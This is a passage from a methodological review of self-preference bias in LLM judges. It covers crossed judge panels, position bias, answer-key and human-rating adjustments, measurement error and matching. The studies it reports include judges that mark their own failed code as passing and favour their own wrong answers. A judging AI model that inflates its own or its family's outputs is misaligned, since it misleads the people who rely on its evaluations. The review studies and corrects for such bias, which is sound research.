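| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The within-judge difference in the last column mixes family preference with answer strength, which is why it correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, so the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge almost neutral. The author effect accounts for about 0.084 of Qwen's 0.160. For Yi, it contributes −0.080, which offsets a family preference as large as Qwen's. Each judge's support for the four families must sum to 2, so the within-judge difference equals $(4P(f,f) - 2)/3$, which depends on a single cell of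 the table and uses none of the other three judges' verdicts.

Comparing judges instead gives positive lifts for all four families, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The overall lift is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The family lifts no longer rise with strength (correlation −0.24). The overall lift stayed positive in all 72 alternative analyses, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen from the judges reduced it to 3.7 points. Part of the lift is also associated with how predictable each text was to the judge.

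The lift also remained after controlling for human opinion. Two language-processing researchers compared 400 pairs without knowing the authors and agreed on 266. All four judges had given verdicts on 248 of these. In a logistic regression on those 248 pairs, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it.

This check is weaker than it looks because the design almost guarantees its result. All four judges compared the same pairs, and each author shared a family with exactly one judge. Any measure of the text alone, including a human verdict, is therefore uncorrelated with whether the judge and author share a family, so adding it to a linear regression would not change the shared-family coefficient. The same is true of the study's controls for length and for each family's strength. A more demanding test would let the effect of the human verdict vary by judge,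 to see whether some judges recognise good answers better than others.

Changing the judges on a panel can change which response wins. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed between a balanced panel of all four families and panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two authors. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses.

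### How presentation order hides preference

Swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs. Ordinary inconsistency cannot explain a rate that high. Suppose a judge prefers one text but is noisy, and picks it with probability $p$ each time, independently. The two verdicts conflict when the judge picks the preferred text exactly once, which has probability

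$$2p(1-p) \leq 0.5.$$

The maximum is reached when the judge is tossing a coin. Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability $q$. Its verdicts conflict when it picks the same position twice, which has probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 \geq 0.5.$$

Under this model, Gemma's reversal of 78.8% of pairs corresponds to $q \approx 0.88$, and Yi's reversal of 53.4% to $q \approx 0.63$. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below the limit, so their reversals could come from noise, position or both.

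Awuni and colleagues scored a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict. This keeps a preference for one position from being mistaken for a preference for one family, but it also discards real family preference. For example, a judge might add one point to whichever response comes first and half a point to its own family's response. When the two texts are equally good, the first one wins in both orders, so the pair counts as a tie and the half-point family bonus goes undetected.

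Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the overall lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues point out that this is not a corrected estimate, because selecting pairs by their verdicts changes both the pairs and the balance of judges. If consistency were equally common everywhere, dropping the reversed pairs would raise the lift only to about 15 points (6.7 divided by 0.446).

Newer judges depend less on order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in both orders, and the verdicts were consistent on 78.5% to 89.4% of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, far smaller than their bias toward certain styles. The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on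 order. The model chose the second summary both times on 794 of these pairs and the first both times on only one.

### Medical answers ranked by their own authors

The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues is a crossed panel in which judges did grade their own work. Its eight models comprised two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each judge saw the answers in random order and scored them on five criteria before ranking them. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, the bias of judge $j$ is

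$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

This approach compares how different judges rate the same author's answers. Every judge's ranks average 4.5, so a judge's overall severity doesn't affect the comparison of ranks. Severity does affect rubric scores, which is how GPT-5.6 Terra could rank its own answers higher than the other judges did while scoring them lower.

The average bias was 1.22 places. The reported win rates let us calculate where each judge placed its own answers, because a model that beats a share $w$ of its seven competitors has a mean rank of $1 + 7(1-w)$.

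| Model | Mean rank from itself | Mean rank from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Ansari and colleagues cite Claude Opus 5's modest bias of 0.97 as evidence that the bias comes from the judge, not from the quality of its answers. But the other judges already ranked Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could not have moved them up by more than about one place, and it moved them nearly that far. Qwen 3.8 27B could have moved its own answers up six places but moved them only a third of a place. Using ranks removes an author's average quality from the measure, but quality still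 limits how large the measured bias can be.

The bias did not depend on the scoring criteria. It was 1.26 places when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. In a second task, the eight models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was smaller in this task, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place overall at two turns to last at eight, but Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did at every length.

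Most of the preference seems to extend to the whole family. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it cannot by itself separate self-preference from family preference. Together with the 1.22, however, it can. Let $s$ be the favour a judge shows its own answer and $b$ the favour it shows its sibling's, both measured against the six judges from other families. If both published figures are simple averages over the same rankings, then

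$$s - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{s+b}{2} = 1.27,$$

which gives $s \approx 1.39$ and $b \approx 1.16$. On average, a judge favoured its sibling's answers almost as much as its own. An explanation in which each model recognises exactly its own writing would not predict this.

### Judges that spread their scores differently

With ratings, an interaction can also arise from the way judges use the scale. Suppose no judge has any favourites, but judge $j$ stretches or compresses quality by a factor $s_j$, so that $P(j,c) = a_j + s_j q_c$. Subtracting the judge and author effects leaves

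$$\gamma_{jc} = (s_j - \bar{s})(q_c - \bar{q}).$$

This is positive when a judge that barely varies its scores rates an author whose work is below average, as probably happened with two judges in Chae and colleagues' blind experiment.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in a study of models that process images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote a caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores in total. The researchers averaged these into a table of twelve authors by twelve judges, then standardised the table to the same mean and spread, first for each judge and then for each author. A model's self-preference score is the standardised score it gives its own captions.

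All twelve scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. With them, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

The sign of these scores is more informative than their size. Standardising each author's row divides the judge's extra favour by how much all twelve judges disagree about that author, so no value in a row of twelve can exceed $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.32. InternVL's 3.02 is close to that limit, which means that the other judges largely agreed about its captions and InternVL favoured them more, perhaps by only a few points on the original scale. Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference score shrank because one judge, LLaVA-1.5, gave its captions a very low standardised score of −3.25, which widened the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-preference score nearly doubles to 0.93.

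Koyama and colleagues also found signs of family preference. Four models built on Qwen language models judged one another, and nine of the twelve verdicts were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's components and training data.

### What a positive interaction can mean

Uneven competence can cause a positive interaction, just as favouritism can. Suppose one model answers correctly only in physics and another only in law. As a judge, each picks the correct answer in its own field and guesses at random in the other. If half the questions are on physics and half on law, the physics model's answers win 75% of comparisons when it is the judge and 25% when the law model is. The gap is 50 points, even though neither judge favours itself and every verdict that isn't a guess is correct.

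Shared errors widen the gap. If the physics model mistakes its own wrong legal answers for correct ones, it will choose those too and win every comparison it judges. This is self-preference in the strict sense, because the wrong answers get undeserved credit, but it comes from poor legal knowledge rather than a bias toward its own work. A comment on a forum post about the study by Panickssery and colleagues notes that two copies of one model tend to give the same answer to a question, so each will more often mark the other correct. One of Koyama and colleagues' examples fits this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood in a photograph as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. It then gave the caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their own averages. The model could easily have misread the picture again when judging.

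Judges can also share standards with other models in their family. If models from one family learned to favor cautious wording or a particular kind of evidence, they will both produce it and give higher scores to text that contains it. Whether that counts as bias depends on how quality is defined, and the crossed panel cannot provide that definition because it compares judges only with one another.

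For the same reason, the result depends on which other judges are used. Han and Kim's data include a human vote on every pair. On pairs with one Anthropic system, Claude Opus 5.5 scored that system 0.101 higher than the human voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored it 0.110 lower than the voters did, and GPT-6 Luna scored it 0.245 higher. Opus therefore favours its own provider by 0.211 compared with Gemini, but disfavours it by 0.144 compared with Luna. Luna was an unusual judge, since it ran with reasoning turned off and agreed with voters only slightly more than chance would predict, but without the human votes, nothing in the panel would have identified it as the outlier.

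Relative to the human votes, only some judges preferred their own provider. Han and Kim measured how much more each judge favoured a provider than the human voters did, and compared this excess for the judge's own provider with the excess for the others. The difference was +0.193 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, +0.173 for Claude Opus 5.5 and +0.129 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but −0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and not distinguishable from zero for Luna. In another crossed comparison, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters judged the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

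A preference that every judge shares produces no interaction. If the whole panel overrates one author's style, the excess goes into the author effect $b_c$ and looks like quality. Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Han and Kim report that in the same analysis, twelve models judged 1,460 pairs, and when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise in single votes, but we cannot tell how much comes from a shared bias if the panel contains only language models.

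## Using correct answers and outside raters to measure quality

To distinguish real merit from a preference that every judge on a crossed panel shares, an analyst needs a separate measure of quality, one that does not come from the judge under test. The usual way to use such a measure is regression adjustment, which adds it to the model alongside authorship:

$$Y = c + \delta A + \gamma Q + u.$$

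Here $Q$ is the quality measure, $\gamma$ is how much the judge's score rises with each point of measured quality, and $u$ is everything else that affects the score. The analyst reads $\delta$ as the direct effect of authorship. With one judge, ordinary least squares gives

$$\hat{\delta} = \text{raw gap} - \hat{\gamma}\,(\bar{Q}_{\text{self}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{other}}),$$

where $\hat{\gamma}$ comes from comparing responses by the same author. The regression therefore estimates how much of the raw gap the measured difference in quality should produce, and attributes the rest to authorship. In the running example without an interaction, that is 0.95 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.40.

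This remainder equals the direct effect only if no hidden variable affects both quality and the verdict, and $Q$ captures everything the analyst counts as quality. Researchers have used answer keys, other models' verdicts, and human ratings as $Q$.

### Questions with a correct answer

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used three sets of questions whose answers a program can check: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Each of the eleven judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting choices counted as a tie.

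Two measures use only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct:

$$\text{deserved share} = \frac{\text{times the judge chose its own correct answer}}{\text{times the judge chose its own answer}},$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{times the judge chose its own wrong answer}}{\text{times only the opponent was correct}}.$$

The researchers calculated both for each of the seven opponents, then averaged across opponents. The table gives the results for three of the judges, along with how often each chose its own answer across all questions.

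| Judge | Task | Chose own answer | Deserved share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Code | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |
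| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |

Models that answered more questions correctly chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. More of those choices were also justified. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. They also find that strong models tend to favour their own wrong answers more than weak models do, most clearly on the mathematics and knowledge tasks.

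The deserved share is a poor measure of how well a model judges, because it depends heavily on how often the model's own answers are right. When Qwen2.5-72B faced Mistral-7B on mathematics, it chose its own answer every time only Mistral was correct. Its deserved share was still 99.1%, because Mistral was rarely the only one to be correct, and a judge that always chose its own answer without reading either would have scored at least as high.

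The harmful rate has the opposite weakness, since it can be based on very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B's rate in mathematics was 100% against five opponents, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. The average of 86.2% weights all seven opponents equally, although weak opponents contribute few cases because they seldom solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong.

A judge may also have a high harmful rate because it can't recognise the right solution, so a high rate doesn't show that authorship matters. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by comparing a judge's votes when its own answer is in the pair with its votes when another model's answer replaces it. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference measured.

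Correctness is also a coarse measure of quality. Grading only the final answer gives a solution with one slip in the last line the same mark as nonsense, and a lucky guess the same mark as a clear derivation. If a judge's own correct solutions are also better explained, a regression that controls only for correctness will count the reward for clarity as an effect of authorship. Restricting the analysis to pairs in which only one answer is correct avoids ranking two correct answers, but wrong answers still differ in how convincing they are. A strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would raise its harmful rate even without bias.

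### Checking one criterion at a time

A rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no criteria, and the judge decides whether a response meets each one. If the criterion is that the response contains no commas, a clear explanation or an attractive layout gives the judge no legitimate reason to answer yes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as both authors and judges on criteria that a program can verify. Some criteria came from IFEval, which contains 541 prompts with instructions such as the one about commas. Others came from 177 LiveCodeBench programming problems with 5,685 tests, and each judge had to say whether a program would pass each test.

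Their basic quantity is the overestimation rate $O(j,g)$, the share of the criteria failed by author $g$ that judge $j$ wrongly marks as met. The self-preference ratio divides the judge's rate for its own responses by its average rate for the set $S_j$ of authors outside its family:

$$R_j = \frac{O(j,j)}{\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{g \in S_j} O(j,g)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Unlike the harmful rate, this ratio allows for a judge that is lenient with everyone.

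On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a wide 95% interval (0.48 to 2.53) because it failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed itself on seven of them. The differences were much larger on code.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures marked as passes | Others' failures marked as passes | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
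| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

The difference is closer than the ratio to a controlled direct effect, because it compares how the judge treats two groups of authors when the true result is "fail". The two measures can rank judges differently. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger difference than GPT-oss-120B but a far smaller ratio, because it passes so many failed outputs from all authors. The ratio also cannot be high when a judge is very lenient. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of other authors' failed outputs, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. Neither measure detects a judge that favours itself by failing other authors' correct outputs.

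GPT-5's programs passed 94.2% of the tests, so its few failures may be subtler than other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping responses by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.33 and 2.76. GPT-5's ratio was 13.74 and 14.66 in the two hardest of the four groups they compared, 7.36 in the next and zero in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. GPT-5 was 5.45 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program was its own as when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In the comparison with GPT-oss-120B, it was 7.14 times as likely.

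This is good evidence that the difficulty of the tests does not explain GPT-5's ratio. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one through an obvious error and the other through a misreading of the problem that GPT-5 repeats when it judges. The intervals around the ratios for code are probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts rather than whole problems, which treats errors on the same problem as independent. All the tests for a problem apply to one program, so a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a sound one may get dozens of verdicts wrong at once.

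Reasoning before the verdict had different effects in the two studies. When Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B reason first, its harmful rate in mathematics fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. When Pombal and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to high reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but so did its self-preference ratio, from 0.98 to 1.63. The intervals around the two ratios overlap, so the second rise may not be real. Even if it is, the findings are compatible, because reasoning can reduce a judge's errors on all responses but reduce them least on the judge's own.

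### Other models as the reference

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so some researchers use a panel of other models instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, propose the DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. They assume that a judge chooses its own response with probability $\sigma(d + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d$ is how much better its own response is, and $b$ is its bias. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability $\sigma(d)$. The score is

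$$\text{DBG} = E[\sigma(d + b) - \sigma(d)].$$

In practice, this is the win rate the judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives them. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which are from the same model families as the main judges tested.

One comparison on AlpacaEval shows why the reference is needed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0% on the same pairs, so Qwen looks slightly biased when the two judges are compared. But the panel gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 percentage points.

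Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also report that larger judges are less biased. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own responses against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Poor judging could produce the same pattern. Suppose the panel chose the smallest model's responses only 8.3% of the time. A judge that chose at random would pick them 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 41.7, with no preference for its own responses. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats all judges as equally responsive to quality.

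The DBG score is easier to interpret when the panel rates two models about equally. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B chose its own responses over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 53.8% of the time, while the panel chose them 49.0% of the time. Random choices would have given a DBG score of 1.0 rather than the observed 4.8. An analyst can also allow for weak judging by estimating a separate slope on quality for each judge.

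None of these changes helps if the panel is also biased toward the judge's responses. The DBG score is roughly the judge's bias minus the panel's average bias, so a preference they share cancels out. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues assume that the panel members' biases are small or average to about zero. They compared the panel with human annotators on 100 pairs of responses from two Llama models. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74 pairs and gave the stronger model similar win rates, 66% and 63%. This supports using the panel as a general measure of quality, but a test on one pair of models cannot show that the panel treats all models alike.

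Pombal and colleagues provide evidence that models share errors. On LiveCodeBench tests that every author's program failed, the only correct verdict is "fail", yet the five largest judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, so the judges were passing some of the same failures. A majority vote of five judges reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20.15 to 4.18. The majority could be wrong only if at least two judges besides GPT-5 were wrong, so judges from other families also passed GPT-5's failures unusually often. Those failures may have been hard to detect, or the judges may have shared GPT-5's misunderstanding. In either case, the panel would overrate GPT-5's code.

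Including models from a judge's own family in the reference panel can make its self-preference look smaller. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues had no answer key and used a majority vote of five models, including GPT-oss-120B. When they removed the judge's family from the panel, the self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5. Even with the full panel as the reference, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. Leaving out the judge's own family is a sensible minimum, but models from different companies may still share training data or be trained on one another's output.

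### Human ratings and a regression for many judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the quality measure. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators and the same nine models rated each response on six dimensions, including completeness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. If $Q_{idm}$ is the average human rating of model $m$'s response to prompt $i$ on dimension $d$, the score from judge $j$ follows

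$$Y_{idmj} = \alpha + a_j + \gamma_j Q_{idm} + \delta_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_{f(j)}\,[m \text{ is a relative of } j] + \eta_d + u_{idmj}.$$

Each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The term $a_j$ is the judge's severity, and the slope $\gamma_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ratings. The coefficient $\delta_j$ is the judge's self-preference, $\lambda_{f(j)}$ is its family's preference for other models in the family, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the dimension. Each judge has its own slope so that one that barely varies its scores does not automatically appear to favour weak authors.

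Estimated self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that it is comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

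Self-preference varied between dimensions in ways the overall coefficients don't show. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses most on logical correctness. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from faithfulness. The Llama judges gave low faithfulness scores, especially to their own responses, although the human raters saw little difference between models.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues assume that human ratings are unbiased and that judges and humans share any preferences other than self-preference, such as a preference for long responses. If a judge favors long responses more than humans do but writes short ones itself, its length preference can offset its self-preference and hide it. The researchers added a separate length term for each judge, which left the results almost unchanged. Their main conclusions also held when they fitted curves instead of straight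 lines, used statistical models suited to ordered ratings, or replaced the human ratings with those of LLMs from an excluded family. This last check makes it less likely that a peculiarity of the human raters explains the results, but it cannot detect a preference that humans and LLMs share.

### How errors in the measure change the split

The assumption that human ratings capture quality accurately is hard to meet. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, notes that error in measuring the mediator has received much less attention than confounding, although many fields can measure mediators only imprecisely. For LLM judges, random and systematic errors have different effects, and both effects follow from the formula for $\hat{\delta}$.

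Suppose first that a rater reports true quality plus random noise, $Q = M + e$. Reliability, $r$, is the share of the variation in ratings of one author's responses that reflects real differences in quality:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(M \mid A)}{\text{Var}(M \mid A) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

Noisy ratings predict the judge's scores less well, so the estimated slope shrinks from $\gamma$ to $r\gamma$. The average quality gap stays the same because the noise averages out. With a reliability of $r = 0.6$, the running example gives a slope of 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and an indirect effect of 0.33 × 1 = 0.33. The estimated direct effect is then 0.95 − 0.33 = 0.62, compared with a true value of 0.40. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a study of methods that use genetic variants, likewise found in simulations that random error in a continuous mediator leads standard methods to underestimate the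 mediated effect.

Collecting more responses does not remove this error. It only makes the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

Now suppose that the ratings have no noise but the outside rater overrates the judge's responses by 0.3, perhaps because both like the same style. The slope is still 0.55, but the measured quality gap grows from 1 to 1.3. The indirect effect becomes 0.55 × 1.3 = 0.715 and the direct effect falls to 0.235. If the rater overrates the judge's responses by $h$ and the true quality gap is $\Delta$, the general result is

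$$\hat{\delta} = \delta + \gamma\,[(1-r)\Delta - rh].$$

| Quality measure | Estimated slope | Measured gap | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Random error, reliability 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Overrates the judge's responses by 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0.715 | 0.235 |
| Both errors | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.429 | 0.521 |

The direction of the first error depends on which model's responses are better. When the judge's responses are better, random error makes the judge look more biased than it is. If the judge's responses were one point worse than the other model's, the raw gap would be −0.15 and the estimated direct effect would be 0.18 instead of 0.40.

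This matters for the results in *Play Favorites*. Agreement among the human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), averaged 0.28. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, faithfulness and logical robustness. If we treat alpha as a rough estimate of one rater's reliability, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

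$$r_k = \frac{k r_1}{1 + (k-1) r_1},$$

which gives 0.54 for three raters. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that all three raters agreed exactly in 81% of cases and that alpha can be misleading when most responses receive top marks. For regression adjustment, however, a low alpha is still a problem. When nearly every response gets the same mark, the ratings contain little information about which responses are better.

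Random error would tend to produce positive estimates for the strongest models and negative ones for the weakest. Two of the better judges in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had positive estimates, while Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest models, had a negative one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. When they removed the weakest models' responses, which narrowed the differences in quality, the self-preference estimates fell slightly.

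Random error probably does not explain the whole effect. Suppose a judge's scores rise one for one with true quality and the reliability is 0.54. Random error would then produce an apparent self-preference of 0.02 only if the judge's own responses were better than the others by 0.02 / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.04. That is a large gap when most average scores lie within a range of 0.10.

### Correcting the measure

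The simplest correction is to collect more ratings. If one rater's reliability is 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of 0.82, and the estimated direct effect in the running example falls from 0.62 to 0.50. With ten raters, it falls to 0.43. This works only if the raters make independent errors. Averaging ten ratings from the same model reduces the randomness in its output but leaves its consistent mistakes.

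An analyst can also estimate the reliability, $r$, and correct the slope by dividing it by $r$. In the example, 0.33 / 0.6 restores the true slope of 0.55 and the direct effect of 0.40. The analyst can estimate $r$ as the correlation between two independent ratings of each response, calculated within one author's responses. Including differences between authors would usually make the estimate too high. The correction is sensitive to this estimate. Assuming a reliability of 0.5 would give a direct effect of 0.29, while assuming 0.7 would give 0.48.

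Correcting for random error alone can make the estimate worse. When both random error and rater bias are present, the uncorrected direct effect in the table is 0.521, which is 0.121 too high. Dividing the slope by the reliability lowers it to 0.235, which is 0.165 too low, because the random error had been offsetting the rater's bias.

Detecting a rater's bias requires trusted labels for some responses by every author. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe such a procedure for ranking systems. They collect trusted labels for a small share of responses and use them to convert judge scores into predicted labels. They then check whether the average difference between the trusted and predicted labels is zero for each system. If it isn't, the conversion does not work for that system. They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five systems. The conversion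 passed the check for three systems but failed for one that they had instructed to be unhelpful, whose trusted labels were on average 0.31 lower than predicted. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistical procedure but doesn't show that the converted scores match human opinion.

The same idea can correct both errors in a mediation analysis. The analyst has people rate a random sample of each author's responses, then fits a regression that predicts the human rating from the panel's rating and authorship. The predicted ratings replace $Q$ for all responses. Including authorship removes the overrating of 0.3, and the fitted slope accounts for the panel's noise, so the running example again gives 0.40 and 0.55. The human ratings can also be noisy, as long as their errors are unrelated to authorship and to the panel's errors. The bias remains if the human raters,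 like the panel, favor the judge's style and the analyst does not count that style as quality.

The human sample has to be fairly large. If the human and predicted ratings typically differ by one point, it takes about 770 human-rated responses per author to estimate the panel's bias toward one of two authors to within 0.1 point with 95% confidence. In the running example, a 0.1-point error in that bias would change the direct effect by 0.055.

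## Comparing responses of matched quality

Regression adjustment estimates the effect of authorship from a line fitted to responses of every quality. With matching, the analyst picks a quality level, finds responses at that level by the judge's model and by other models, preferably to the same prompt, and compares the judge's verdicts on them without fitting a line. The average difference estimates the controlled direct effect at that level.

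### How matching differs from regression

The two methods agree if the judge's score is a linear function of authorship and quality with no interaction. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the controlled direct effect is then the regression coefficient on the treatment. The methods differ when the bonus for the judge's own work depends on quality. In the worked example with an interaction, matching at quality 6 gives 0.40 and matching at quality 9 gives 0.55, while a regression without the interaction term gives a single average across quality levels.

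Matching at a single level also requires less of the data, because the assumptions about confounding and overlap have to hold only at that level (*Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, 2020). For example, a study of wrong answers needs both models to get some questions of each kind wrong, but it doesn't need both to get some right.

Blackwell and Strezhnev (2021) developed a form of matching called telescope matching, which can estimate, for example, how job training affects health with employment held fixed. Real matches are rarely exact, so the method adjusts each one by the difference a regression predicts between a person and their match. Language models can all answer the same question, so their responses can be matched exactly on the prompt, but matching them on quality is difficult.

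### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues match on wrong answers. A judge first compares its own response with a reference model's response to the same question. The judge's vote for itself, $v_{\text{own}}$, is the probability it assigns to choosing its own response, averaged over both orders of presentation. An answer key or a panel of outside models determines which response is better.

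The first step splits these votes. Let $\text{Acc}$ be the share of questions on which the judge's response is better, $D$ its average vote for itself on those questions (deserved), and $U$ its average vote for itself on the others (undeserved). Then

$$\text{average self-vote} - \text{Acc} = (1-\text{Acc})\,U - \text{Acc}\,(1-D).$$

The first term on the right is the credit the judge gives its own responses when they are worse, and the second is the credit it withholds from them when they are better.

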